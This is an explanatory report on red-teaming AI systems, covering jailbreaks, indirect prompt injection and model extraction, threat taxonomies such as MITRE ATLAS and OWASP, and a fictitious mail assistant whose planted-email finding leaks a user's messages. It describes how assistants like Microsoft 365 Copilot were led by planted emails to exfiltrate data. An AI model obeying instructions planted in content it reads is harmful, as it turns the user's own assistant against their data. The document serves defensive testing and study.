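# Red-teaming AI systems for jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection and model extraction: threat libraries, severity, deadlines and retesting

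## The three kinds of attack, and what counts as a finding

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on its owner's behalf to find its faults before an outsider does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Most systems tested this way contain a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

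Red teams often don't fix the problems they find. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, only identifies risks and leaves the mitigations to product teams, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Both groups therefore need the same words for what happened, so that a finding is still understood after it is handed over.

### From war games to language models

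Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace red-teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team plays the adversary while a blue team defends and closes the gaps. Network and airport security adopted the method, and machine learning followed later. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from its existing red-teaming groups. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool classifiers. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

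AI red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a network or application through faults in its software, configuration or access controls. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies and recommends combining them. A penetration tester looks for ways past a control, while an AI red team also counts harmful text that a legitimate account holder can obtain without breaking into anything. Microsoft's team also imitates well-meaning users who trigger failures by accident. A conventional software flaw can usually be exploited every time once someone has found it, but an attack on a language model may work one time in twenty, so the OWASP guide recommends reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail.

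Red-teaming also differs from running a benchmark. Verma and colleagues compare evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them.

### Jailbreak, indirect prompt injection, model extraction

A *jailbreak* is an attack by a user whose input makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. NIST classifies the usual aim as "misuse enablement", a category it added for generative AI because the older categories of availability, integrity and privacy did not cover it.

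In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system then follows them against its user's interest. The attacker doesn't need an account, only control over something the system will later process, which NIST calls resource control. NIST's examples include a model inside an email client that forwards selected messages to an attacker's inbox. Such attacks also occur outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

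*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering parts of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture, through its ordinary query interface, without breaking into a server. NIST's definition covers only architecture and parameters, while the OWASP guide also counts stolen functionality. The wider definition is more useful for a company that sells access to a model, since a rival who has reproduced the behaviour may not need the weights. The OWASP guide adds that the thief can also use the replica to develop further attacks on the original.

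| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | What the attacker gains | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own messages | Output that the developer meant to withhold | People whom the output helps to injure, and the developer |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, usually without an account | Emails, web pages or files that the system processes | The user's data, or actions under the user's authority | Usually the user |
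| Model extraction | A customer, or someone posing as one | Queries, usually many | A working copy, or details of the model's internals | The model's owner |

The categories overlap. A planted email can use the same wording tricks as a jailbreak, and NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. This report classifies such attacks by the channel they arrive through, because the channel affects how an operator can respond. An operator can suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but whoever planted an email may have no account to suspend, and the user whose assistant misbehaved has done nothing wrong.

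### One stream of text

Before a mail assistant answers a request, the software around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any emails that seem relevant into a single input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this merging of trusted instructions with outside data as a general feature of current agents, which are AI systems that act through tools as well as producing text. Labels mark the source of each part, but the model processes the labels and the emails alike as tokens, the short pieces of text it works in.

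The problem is older than AI. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it with the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tones. A standard adopted in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix this cleanly too, by sending the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data.

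David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be repaired this way. A database treats instructions and data as different things, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider may always be able to manipulate into using its privileges, and argues that designers should limit the damage instead of waiting for a fix.

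Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide some direct evidence for this argument in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role label surrounded a piece of text. They used identical text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When they then removed all the labels from an ordinary conversation about gardening, the average confidence that the model's reasoning was reasoning fell only from 85% to 83%. Writing style alone had produced nearly the same internal signal as the label. Text in a user's style still registered mainly as user text when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

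Training can make successful injections rare on known tests. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. These results are compatible with David C's argument, which concerns guarantees, because training has not produced the separation between instructions and data that lets a database engineer consider the problem solved.

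### Why an attack works once and fails the next time

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

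Repeated requests at temperature zero often produce different text, even though the software always picks the most likely token and so should give the same text each time. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

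The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds, so other people's traffic can change an answer. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers matched, but the system ran more slowly. A red team testing a commercial service normally can't control this order.

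A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests moved at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. This evidence is weaker than it may look because the requests contained no jailbreaks, the model that graded the responses introduced some of the changes itself, and the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable what a model should refuse. But even if the true figure is much lower, one refusal does not show that the next attempt will fail.

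An attacker who can retry is more likely to succeed. When CAISI tested five malicious tasks on an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

### The model and the application around it

The *model* is the trained network that turns input text into output text. The *application*, which both users and attackers interact with, is everything its builders put around the model: standing instructions, the code that fetches documents, tools, permissions, filters, logs and the user interface.

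The same model can be safe in one application and exposed in another. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it does show that a model's attack success rate is meaningful only for a named application.

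The choice of model still matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 participants against 13 leading models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not simply depend on how capable they were.

An application's purpose also changes the stakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to attack through the production interface, with the same filters, prompts, tools and permissions, because attacks that succeed against the bare model may fail against the application, and vice versa.

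### An invented example: the mail assistant

This example is fictitious. A company sells other businesses a mail assistant that reads a user's mailbox, summarises new messages as they arrive, drafts replies and can send mail. The assistant runs on a language model that the company tuned itself, and customers can also query the model directly. The company's red team has three open findings.

- **F1.** An outsider's planted email makes the assistant leak the contents of another message in the mailbox. The user clicks nothing.
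- **F2.** A jailbreak yields prohibited content in 3 of 50 attempts.
- **F3.** One customer's pattern of queries looks like an attempt to copy the model.

F1 has close counterparts in real products. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways an email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

F1 also illustrates the difference between four terms that people often confuse. The *technique* is the general method of planting instructions in an email. A *test case* is one concrete, repeatable check of that technique, with a test mailbox holding a decoy message, a particular planted email, and a rule that the attack succeeds if the decoy's text leaves the mailbox. The *finding* is the recorded, reproducible demonstration that the attack worked on a named version of the assistant, together with its effect. The *weakness* is the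 underlying condition that made the attack possible, which here is that text from a stranger can trigger actions that only the user should be able to order. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between technique, procedure, weakness and impact, and note that one attack may exploit several weaknesses and one weakness may need several mitigations. If the company only blocks the wording of the planted email, the attack in this test case will stop working but the weakness will remain.

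F2 shows why a finding needs a success rate. An engineer who tries the jailbreak once will most likely see a refusal and may close the ticket as not reproducible. But if the true rate is 6% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 12 times is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

F3 fits the definition badly because nobody has demonstrated anything. A customer has sent a great many queries, possibly for an innocent reason. F3 is a suspicion until the team shows that queries of that kind and number could yield a useful copy of the model. It still belongs in the same register, because someone has to investigate it and decide what to do about the customer in the meantime.

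All three entries follow one path:

1. **Library:** the team keeps known techniques and their test cases in a maintained collection, drawing on public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists.
2. **Test:** it runs the relevant cases against a named version of the system.
3. **Record:** it writes up what worked, how often and with what effect.
4. **Rank:** it assigns a severity, such as Critical or High.
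5. **Deadline:** the severity sets the time allowed for containment and repair.
6. **Fix:** the system's owners choose a remedy and put it in place.
7. **Retest:** testers attack the repaired system, including with variants of the original attack.
8. **Closure:** someone with the authority to do so accepts the evidence and closes the finding, and its test case goes back into the library.

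## How a threat library is organised

A red team can start its threat library from several public catalogues that name and describe the main attack techniques. Different catalogues sort attacks by what the attacker wants, how the attack works, the harm it causes, or how much practitioners worry about it. None covers a particular company's product, so the team has to add product-specific threats itself.

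### Goals and means in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in conventional networks. MITRE distributes ATLAS as one structured text file, which a red team can load into its own database. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), so a count copied from an older web page will probably be wrong.

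A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. MITRE arranges the tactics in a rough order, from Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to Impact (disrupting or damaging it). Fourteen of the 16 have counterparts in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access, which means gaining a way to query or inspect the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

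A *technique* is a way to achieve a tactic, and a *sub-technique* is a more specific form of a technique. LLM Prompt Injection, for example, has three sub-techniques: Indirect, the kind defined earlier; Direct, in which the attacker enters the instructions as a user; and Triggered, in which an action or event in the victim's environment activates the instructions. The file stores the links between techniques and tactics separately, so one technique can serve several tactics.

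The entries closest to the three kinds of attack look like this:

| Field | LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Jailbreak | Extract AI Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | AML.T0054 | AML.T0024.002 |
| Level | Technique with three sub-techniques | Technique without sub-techniques | Sub-technique of Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Tactic | Execution | Defense Evasion; Privilege Escalation | Exfiltration |
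| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized | Realized | Realized |
| Created | 25 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 13 May 2021 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Link to ATT&CK | None | None | None |

Each entry also has a written description. The platform field gives the kind of system the technique applies to. A fourth value, Enterprise, covers the conventional IT around the AI. About a fifth of all techniques and sub-techniques link to an ATT&CK entry. These are mostly familiar methods, such as phishing or using stolen accounts, that also work against companies running AI.

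MITRE's definitions don't quite match the ones given earlier. Its LLM Jailbreak includes altering a model's weights to remove its safeguards, which a user of a hosted service can't do. Its Direct injection includes a user who misuses the model to produce harmful content, and many people would call that a jailbreak. Its Extract AI Model covers copied behaviour but not recovered weights, and NIST's definition does the reverse, so a team that wants its library to cover both can't rely on either definition alone.

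The level of detail varies too. MITRE's description of LLM Jailbreak names nine common strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation over several turns, but none of them is a sub-technique with its own identifier. A team that wants to know which jailbreak strategies it has tested needs finer categories in that part of its library.

ATLAS also contains case studies, each marked as an Exercise or an Incident. MITRE breaks each case into numbered steps and links each step to a technique and a tactic. One case study covers EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. They sent a user an email containing instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email, it searched the user's other data and leaked what it found through web requests, without the user opening the email or clicking anything. The case is an Exercise because there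 is no evidence that attackers exploited the flaw, which Microsoft has fixed.

Finding F1, the planted email in the invented mail assistant, can be split up in a similar way. An outsider gets text into the mailbox (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AML.T0093). The assistant follows the instructions in that text (Indirect injection, AML.T0051.001). The assistant's own mail tool then sends the data out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086). The main benefit of sorting by goals and means is that it shows defenders the separate places where they could interrupt an attack, in this case three.

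### Grades of evidence

Since September 2025, every ATLAS technique has had a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. *Realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the 2026.07 file, 18 techniques and sub-techniques are Feasible, 92 are Demonstrated and 68 are Realized. A team with little time can use the maturity filter, which Cunningham (2026) lists among the recent additions to ATLAS, to start with the techniques that attackers have already used.

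LLM Prompt Injection as a whole is graded Realized, but of its three sub-techniques only Direct injection has that grade. Indirect and Triggered injection are graded Demonstrated, so a team that copied the parent's grade into its entry for F1 would overstate the public evidence. The lower grade may be out of date, since Barracuda found phishing emails in which attackers tried indirect injection, although an attempt is weaker evidence than a documented success.

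ATLAS can also give similar acts different grades. It lists getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) both as exfiltration, graded Feasible, and as discovery, graded Demonstrated. The difference in grades probably reflects which case studies MITRE has linked to each entry more than any real difference in the attack.

A technique's maturity grade reflects evidence from anywhere in the world, so a technique graded Feasible may still work the first time a team tries it on its own product. The grade is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but it is little help in judging how serious a successful attack would be.

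### OWASP's ranked list

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications tells developers which risks to worry about first. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. The risks, in the order that Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives, are:

1. **Prompt injection:** input that makes a model act against its instructions.
2. **Sensitive information disclosure:** output that reveals private or confidential data.
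3. **Excessive agency:** more tools, permissions or freedom to act than the task requires.
4. **Supply chain:** compromised models, data or software from outside suppliers.
5. **Data and model poisoning:** tampering with training data or with the model itself.
6. **Unbounded consumption:** use without effective limits, which can exhaust a service or run up its costs.
7. **Misinformation:** false output that people rely on.
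8. **Hidden context exposure:** leaks of material in the model's input that users aren't meant to see.
9. **Vector and embedding weaknesses:** faults in the indexes that applications search to find documents for the model.
10. **Improper output handling:** passing a model's output to other software without checking it.

SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the revision to the growing use of agents and of systems that retrieve documents for a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first despite relatively few recorded cases, so the ranking reflects more than the number of incidents.

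A list of ten is easy to explain to managers and useful for checking a test plan for obvious gaps. It works less well as the main structure of a library because it mixes different kinds of category. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault. F1 belongs in all three. It starts with an injection, ends with a disclosure, and works because the assistant can send mail without asking anyone.

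Model copying has no category of its own. OWASP's 2025 edition treated it as a form of unbounded consumption, and the 2026 edition keeps that heading. The two are connected because copying a model usually takes many queries, which a limit on use would restrict. But a company worried about a rival stealing its model is unlikely to look under that heading.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and its list for language models includes a mapping to it. The mail assistant needs both lists because it is a language-model application that also acts through tools. The 2026 edition also maps its risks to ATLAS, NIST's work and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, so a team that starts with OWASP's list can move to a more detailed scheme later.

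### Objectives, impacts and an ontology

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's objective: to make a system unavailable, undermine its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts prompt attacks by impact into goal hijacking, guardrail bypass, information leakage and infrastructure attack.

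Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team uses an ontology, a fixed set of elements for describing any finding, rather than a list of attacks. The elements are the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness, and the impact. For F1, the system is the mail assistant and the actor is an outsider who can send email. Because the actor is a separate element, the ontology can also describe failures that an ordinary user causes by accident, which don't fit naturally in a catalogue of adversary behaviour.

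The ontology is useful because it requires testers to record the weakness and the impact separately from the technique, and product teams need both when they choose a fix. It doesn't list which attacks exist, so it can't replace ATLAS.

### Is "prompt injection" one thing?

Several of these schemes rely on the term "prompt injection", which the security company HiddenLayer considers too vague for classification. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* notes that people use it for a delivery mechanism (in F1, the planted email), a technique (the wording that makes the assistant comply), a behaviour of the model (the assistant's compliance), an attacker's objective (the theft of a message) or an impact (the exposure of the user's data). Two engineers could agree that F1 is a prompt injection while one is thinking of the email and the other of the data exposure, and they would then look for different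 fixes.

Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, bases the company's Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy on what a defender can observe. A defender can see the prompt and what the system did in response, but not what the attacker wanted, unless the attacker reveals it. The taxonomy therefore separates techniques, which describe how a prompt works, from objectives, which are an interpretation of the attacker's purpose.

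Lu's criticism of ATT&CK's structure follows from this. ATT&CK's tactics are goals, and one prompt can serve many goals, so sorting by tactic puts identical prompts in different places. The criticism also applies to ATLAS. MITRE links LLM Jailbreak to Defense Evasion when the attacker wants withheld information or harmful content, and to Privilege Escalation when the attacker wants to use an agent's tools, though the prompt might be the same in both cases.

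HiddenLayer's own first list of objectives also mixed steps with results, putting evasion of input and output filters, which is usually a step towards something else, next to data leakage, which is a result. The June 2026 revision replaced that list with 22 objectives grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional headings of information security. By the same reasoning, guardrail bypass fits poorly in Unit 42's list of impacts, because an attacker normally bypasses a guardrail to obtain something.

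The argument matters most for attacks that a company observes from outside. A red team chooses its objective before the test, so it can record that objective as a fact. The objective is harder to establish in F3, where a customer's queries look like an attempt to copy the model. ATLAS has one entry for extracting a model and another, Train Proxy via Replication, for copying a model to prepare further attacks. The two entries describe the method in almost the same words and differ only in purpose, which nobody can determine from the queries logged in F3.

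One attacker may also have both purposes. In another ATLAS case study, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley copied commercial translation services by querying them. They then used their copy to find inputs that made the real services produce wrong or vulgar translations. For F3, it makes sense to record the pattern of queries and list the customer's purpose as unknown until there is evidence for it.

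HiddenLayer and NIST also disagree about where jailbreaks belong. HiddenLayer puts prohibited content under integrity, because the system is behaving in a way its operator did not intend. NIST gives jailbreaks their own category, misuse enablement. Both choices are defensible, but a chart of "integrity findings" will include F2 under HiddenLayer's scheme and omit it under NIST's.

### Sorting by technique, impact or component

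For a company's own library, the practical choice is between three ways of sorting, and each suits different readers.

Sorting by technique suits testers because test cases for one technique can often share a set-up and a rule for success, and gaps in testing are easy to see. The disadvantage is that new techniques keep appearing and existing ones get merged. In a single release, HiddenLayer removed four techniques as separate entries, including one for text drawn out of characters, and turned three more into subtypes or examples of others. If a library follows every change in a public scheme, its entries have to be refiled constantly.

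Sorting threats by impact helps the people who set business priorities see which attacks expose customers' data. But the same impact can have unrelated causes that need very different repairs. For example, a planted email and a misconfigured sharing permission can both expose a private message.

Engineers who fix flaws will probably prefer sorting by component, because it shows whose code is involved. It also shows which parts of a product nobody has attacked. MITRE ATLAS recommends that red teams consider the whole system, including the model, an agent's memory and tools, retrieval, permissions and human workflows. But a single attack can involve several components. F1 involves the mail reader, the code that assembles the model's input, the model and the mail-sending tool. Filing it under only one of these would hide it from the teams responsible for the others.

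A red team's library is probably best organised primarily by technique, because a test case by definition checks for a technique. Each entry can also have searchable fields for impact and component, so that managers and engineers can produce their own views of the library.

### What an organisation adds

A public entry describes an attack in general terms, so the organisation has to add several things before a tester can run it against a product and interpret the result.

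*Preconditions* are what must be true of the product for the attack to work. F1 requires an assistant that reads incoming mail automatically and can send mail without asking. If engineers change either of these, the team knows from the entry to rerun the test and expect a different result. *Affected components* are the parts of the product that the attack passes through.

One technique usually needs several *test cases*. Each has a *success rule*, which must be precise enough for two people to reach the same verdict. "Text from the decoy message left the mailbox" is precise enough, but "the assistant behaved suspiciously" is not.

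The *expected control* is the defence that should stop the attack. When an attack succeeds, this field lets the team distinguish a control that failed from one that nobody had built, which matters because the two need different repairs.

An *owner* keeps the entry correct and answers questions about it. The *source* is where the technique came from, such as a published paper, a customer's report or the team's own testing. The *last-run date* and the version tested keep people from relying on old results, because an attack's failure eight months ago against a different model is weak evidence about today's product.

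The last addition is *access restrictions*, because a collection of working attacks would help anyone who wanted to attack the company's product. The company can let all its engineers read the general description and the success rule, but let only the testers and the people working on the fix open the attack texts.

These fields also support the process that MITRE ATLAS recommends in an entry on AI red teams added in July 2026. MITRE advises teams to define success criteria before they start, assign findings to owners, retest corrected systems and, where appropriate, turn confirmed failures into regression tests. These steps are hard to carry out with a library that contains only prompts.

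### The library entry behind F1

The fictitious company's entry for the attack in F1 might look like this. The attack texts are in a separate, restricted store.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number and title | LIB-014: Planted email makes the assistant disclose another message |
| Kind of attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Primary technique | ATLAS AML.T0051.001, Indirect (Demonstrated, version 2026.07) |
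| Related techniques | ATLAS AML.T0093 (entry through a public-facing application) and AML.T0086 (exfiltration through an agent's tool) |
| Actor | An outsider with no account who knows the user's email address |
| Preconditions | The assistant summarises new mail automatically, can read other messages in the mailbox, and can send mail without the user's approval |
| Affected components | Mail reader, input assembly, model, mail-sending tool |
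| Weakness | A stranger's text can trigger actions that only the user should be able to order |
| Impact | Confidentiality: exposure of the user's mail |
| Test cases | Three, with the instructions placed in a message body, an attachment and a calendar invitation; each uses a test mailbox containing a decoy message |
| Success rule | Any text from the decoy message leaves the test mailbox by any route |
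| Expected control | The mail-sending tool requires the user's confirmation once outside content has entered the model's input (ATLAS mitigation AML.M0030) |
| Owner | Red-team lead for the entry; mail-tools team for the control |
| Source | Internal testing; the public EchoLeak case is similar |
| Last run | 1 December 2026, current production version; attack succeeded |
| Linked finding | F1, open |
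| Access | All engineers can read this entry; only the red team and the engineers assigned to F1 can open the attack texts |

The entry and the finding are separate records. The team will eventually close F1, but LIB-014 stays in the library so that the team can run its test cases against later versions. If the same attack works on another of the company's products, the team opens a new finding and links it to the same entry. The entry has no severity field because the same technique could be trivial in a product that can't send anything and very serious in one that can.

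### Counting each attack once

Cross-mapping means recording where one entry belongs in several public schemes. It lets a company answer a customer who asks about OWASP and a security team that works with ATLAS from the same library. The three findings in the mail assistant could map as follows:

| Finding | ATLAS | Closest OWASP 2026 risks | NIST objective | HiddenLayer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
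| F1: planted email | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0093, AML.T0086 | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency | Privacy | Confidentiality: theft of user data |
| F2: jailbreak | AML.T0054, AML.T0051.000 | Prompt injection | Misuse enablement | Integrity: content policy violation |
| F3: suspected copying | AML.T0024.002, AML.T0005.001, AML.T0048.004 | Unbounded consumption | Privacy | Confidentiality: model extraction |

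Three findings produce eight ATLAS labels and five OWASP labels, so a chart that added up the labels would make the product look much worse than it is. The count for model copying would be the most inflated. ATLAS has two entries for the act of copying and another for the resulting loss, AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), so one suspicious customer could appear on the chart as three attacks.

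The company can prevent this by giving every entry a unique, permanent number and exactly one primary technique. Totals then count entries, and the other labels are used only for searching. Labels are still the right thing to count when checking whether the team has tested a given technique. For example, LIB-014 tests exfiltration through an agent's tool, even though that isn't its primary technique. A test of Indirect injection is also a test of its parent technique, LLM Prompt Injection, so a total that includes both levels counts it twice.

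Testers also need a written rule for choosing labels. The mail assistant processes messages when they arrive, so one tester might file F1 under Indirect injection and another under Triggered injection. Neither would be wrong, but the library would appear to contain two problems. The rule could be, for example, that the channel always determines the primary technique.

Mappings also go out of date. Cisco's *AI Safety Security Taxonomy* maps its own terms to OWASP and ATLAS identifiers, and it lists targeted data poisoning as LLM04 in OWASP and AML.T0020 in ATLAS. The OWASP number is a rank from an earlier edition. In the 2026 list, data and model poisoning is fifth and supply chain risk is fourth, so a reader who looks up number four will find the wrong risk. MITRE has also renamed its entry from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning", but AML.T0020 still leads to it. A library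 should therefore store the edition with every OWASP number and match ATLAS entries by identifier instead of by name.

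## Keeping the library current and checking what it covers

A complete threat library can have large gaps within six months as researchers publish new attacks and engineers change the product. The team needs a routine for adding entries and a way to measure what the library still misses.

### From a report to an entry

New entries mostly come from incidents, bug reports, research papers and the team's own tests. Incidents show what real attackers do, though victims often publish little technical detail. Bug reports concern the company's own product, so the team can usually check them quickly. Papers give more detail, but often about models the company doesn't use. *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes new ATLAS case studies that also draw on a mix of sources, including real attacks and realistic red-team exercises.

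Suppose an outside researcher tells the fictitious company that a spreadsheet attached to an email made the mail assistant leak another message. A tester first confirms the report by repeating the attack in a test mailbox enough times to estimate its success rate. Public catalogues differ in how much proof they require for an entry. MITRE ATT&CK excludes techniques seen only in laboratories or red-team exercises, whereas ATLAS accepts them and grades the evidence. ATLAS's policy suits the company better because it wants to fix flaws before real attackers use them.

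Next, the tester looks for duplicates, which are hard to spot by name. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found one attack, GCG, under 29 names across 376 papers. GCG is an automated search for text that makes a model comply. When the researchers merged all the names in their collection, 6,366 mentions shrank to 2,521 distinct attacks. But merging can go too far. One category in their scheme absorbed 126 different attacks that use altered images, so a team that tested one of them could wrongly believe it had tested them all.

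The tester then identifies the general technique by finding out which features of the example the attack depends on. If the file type makes no difference, the technique is planting instructions in something the assistant reads. The library already has that technique under LIB-014, with a test case for attachments, so the spreadsheet becomes a fourth test case there instead of a new entry. It can use the same success rule as the other three.

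As soon as a researcher's report arrives, someone should move the attack text to the restricted store and leave only a link in the ticket. The report contains a working attack and may be in a ticketing system that much of the company can read.

Eventually the team may retire the test case, for example because the assistant no longer opens attachments. The team should keep the record, with the date and the reason, in case the feature returns. Repeated failure of the attack is a weaker reason to retire a case, because the next version of the model may be vulnerable again. The team can run such a case less often instead.

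### Following ATLAS month by month

MITRE used to update its catalogue irregularly. The MITRE ATLAS website lists three updates in 2024, in January, March and October. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases. It also describes the first Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing a major AI security incident soon after it happens.

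Contributing has also become easier. MITRE ATLAS's *March 2022* (2022) release notes describe a process in which contributors built a case study in a web form, downloaded the file and emailed it to MITRE. The newer submission process also accepts proposals for techniques, mitigations and wider changes. The phase of work that ended in April 2026 involved sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

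A company that uses ATLAS can compare each month's file with the previous one by identifier, then decide whether each new or changed entry applies to its product. Without these updates, a library that covered every technique in the September 2025 version would cover at most 65% of those in the July 2026 version.

### When votes and incidents disagree

A team can't write tests for every new entry at once, so it has to decide which threats matter most. OWASP had to make the same decision for its 2026 list. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, told the software-security company ReversingLabs.

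The practitioners' vote supplies three-quarters of each risk's final weight and the incidents supply one-quarter. The project's leaders kept the vote dominant because the list is meant to express a consensus, and one unusual year of incidents could otherwise overturn it. Some invented scores out of ten show how much the weights matter:

| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
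|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared but rarely recorded | 10 | 1 | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| Feared and often recorded | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Little feared but often recorded | 2 | 9 | 3.75 | 5.5 |

With the vote at three-quarters, the feared but rarely recorded risk comes first. With equal weights it ties for last.

Prompt injection resembles the first row. It finished first, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation resembles the last row. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this gap as the widest on the list. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh.

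OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and the count understates the danger. The explanation is plausible, but people could use it to excuse a low count for almost any risk they worry about.

Alternatively, practitioners may overrate prompt injection. People who defend systems for a living may give too much weight to risks that involve an attacker, and their low ranking of misinformation, which needs no attacker, is consistent with this. Some also have a commercial interest in the threat. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the ranking, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

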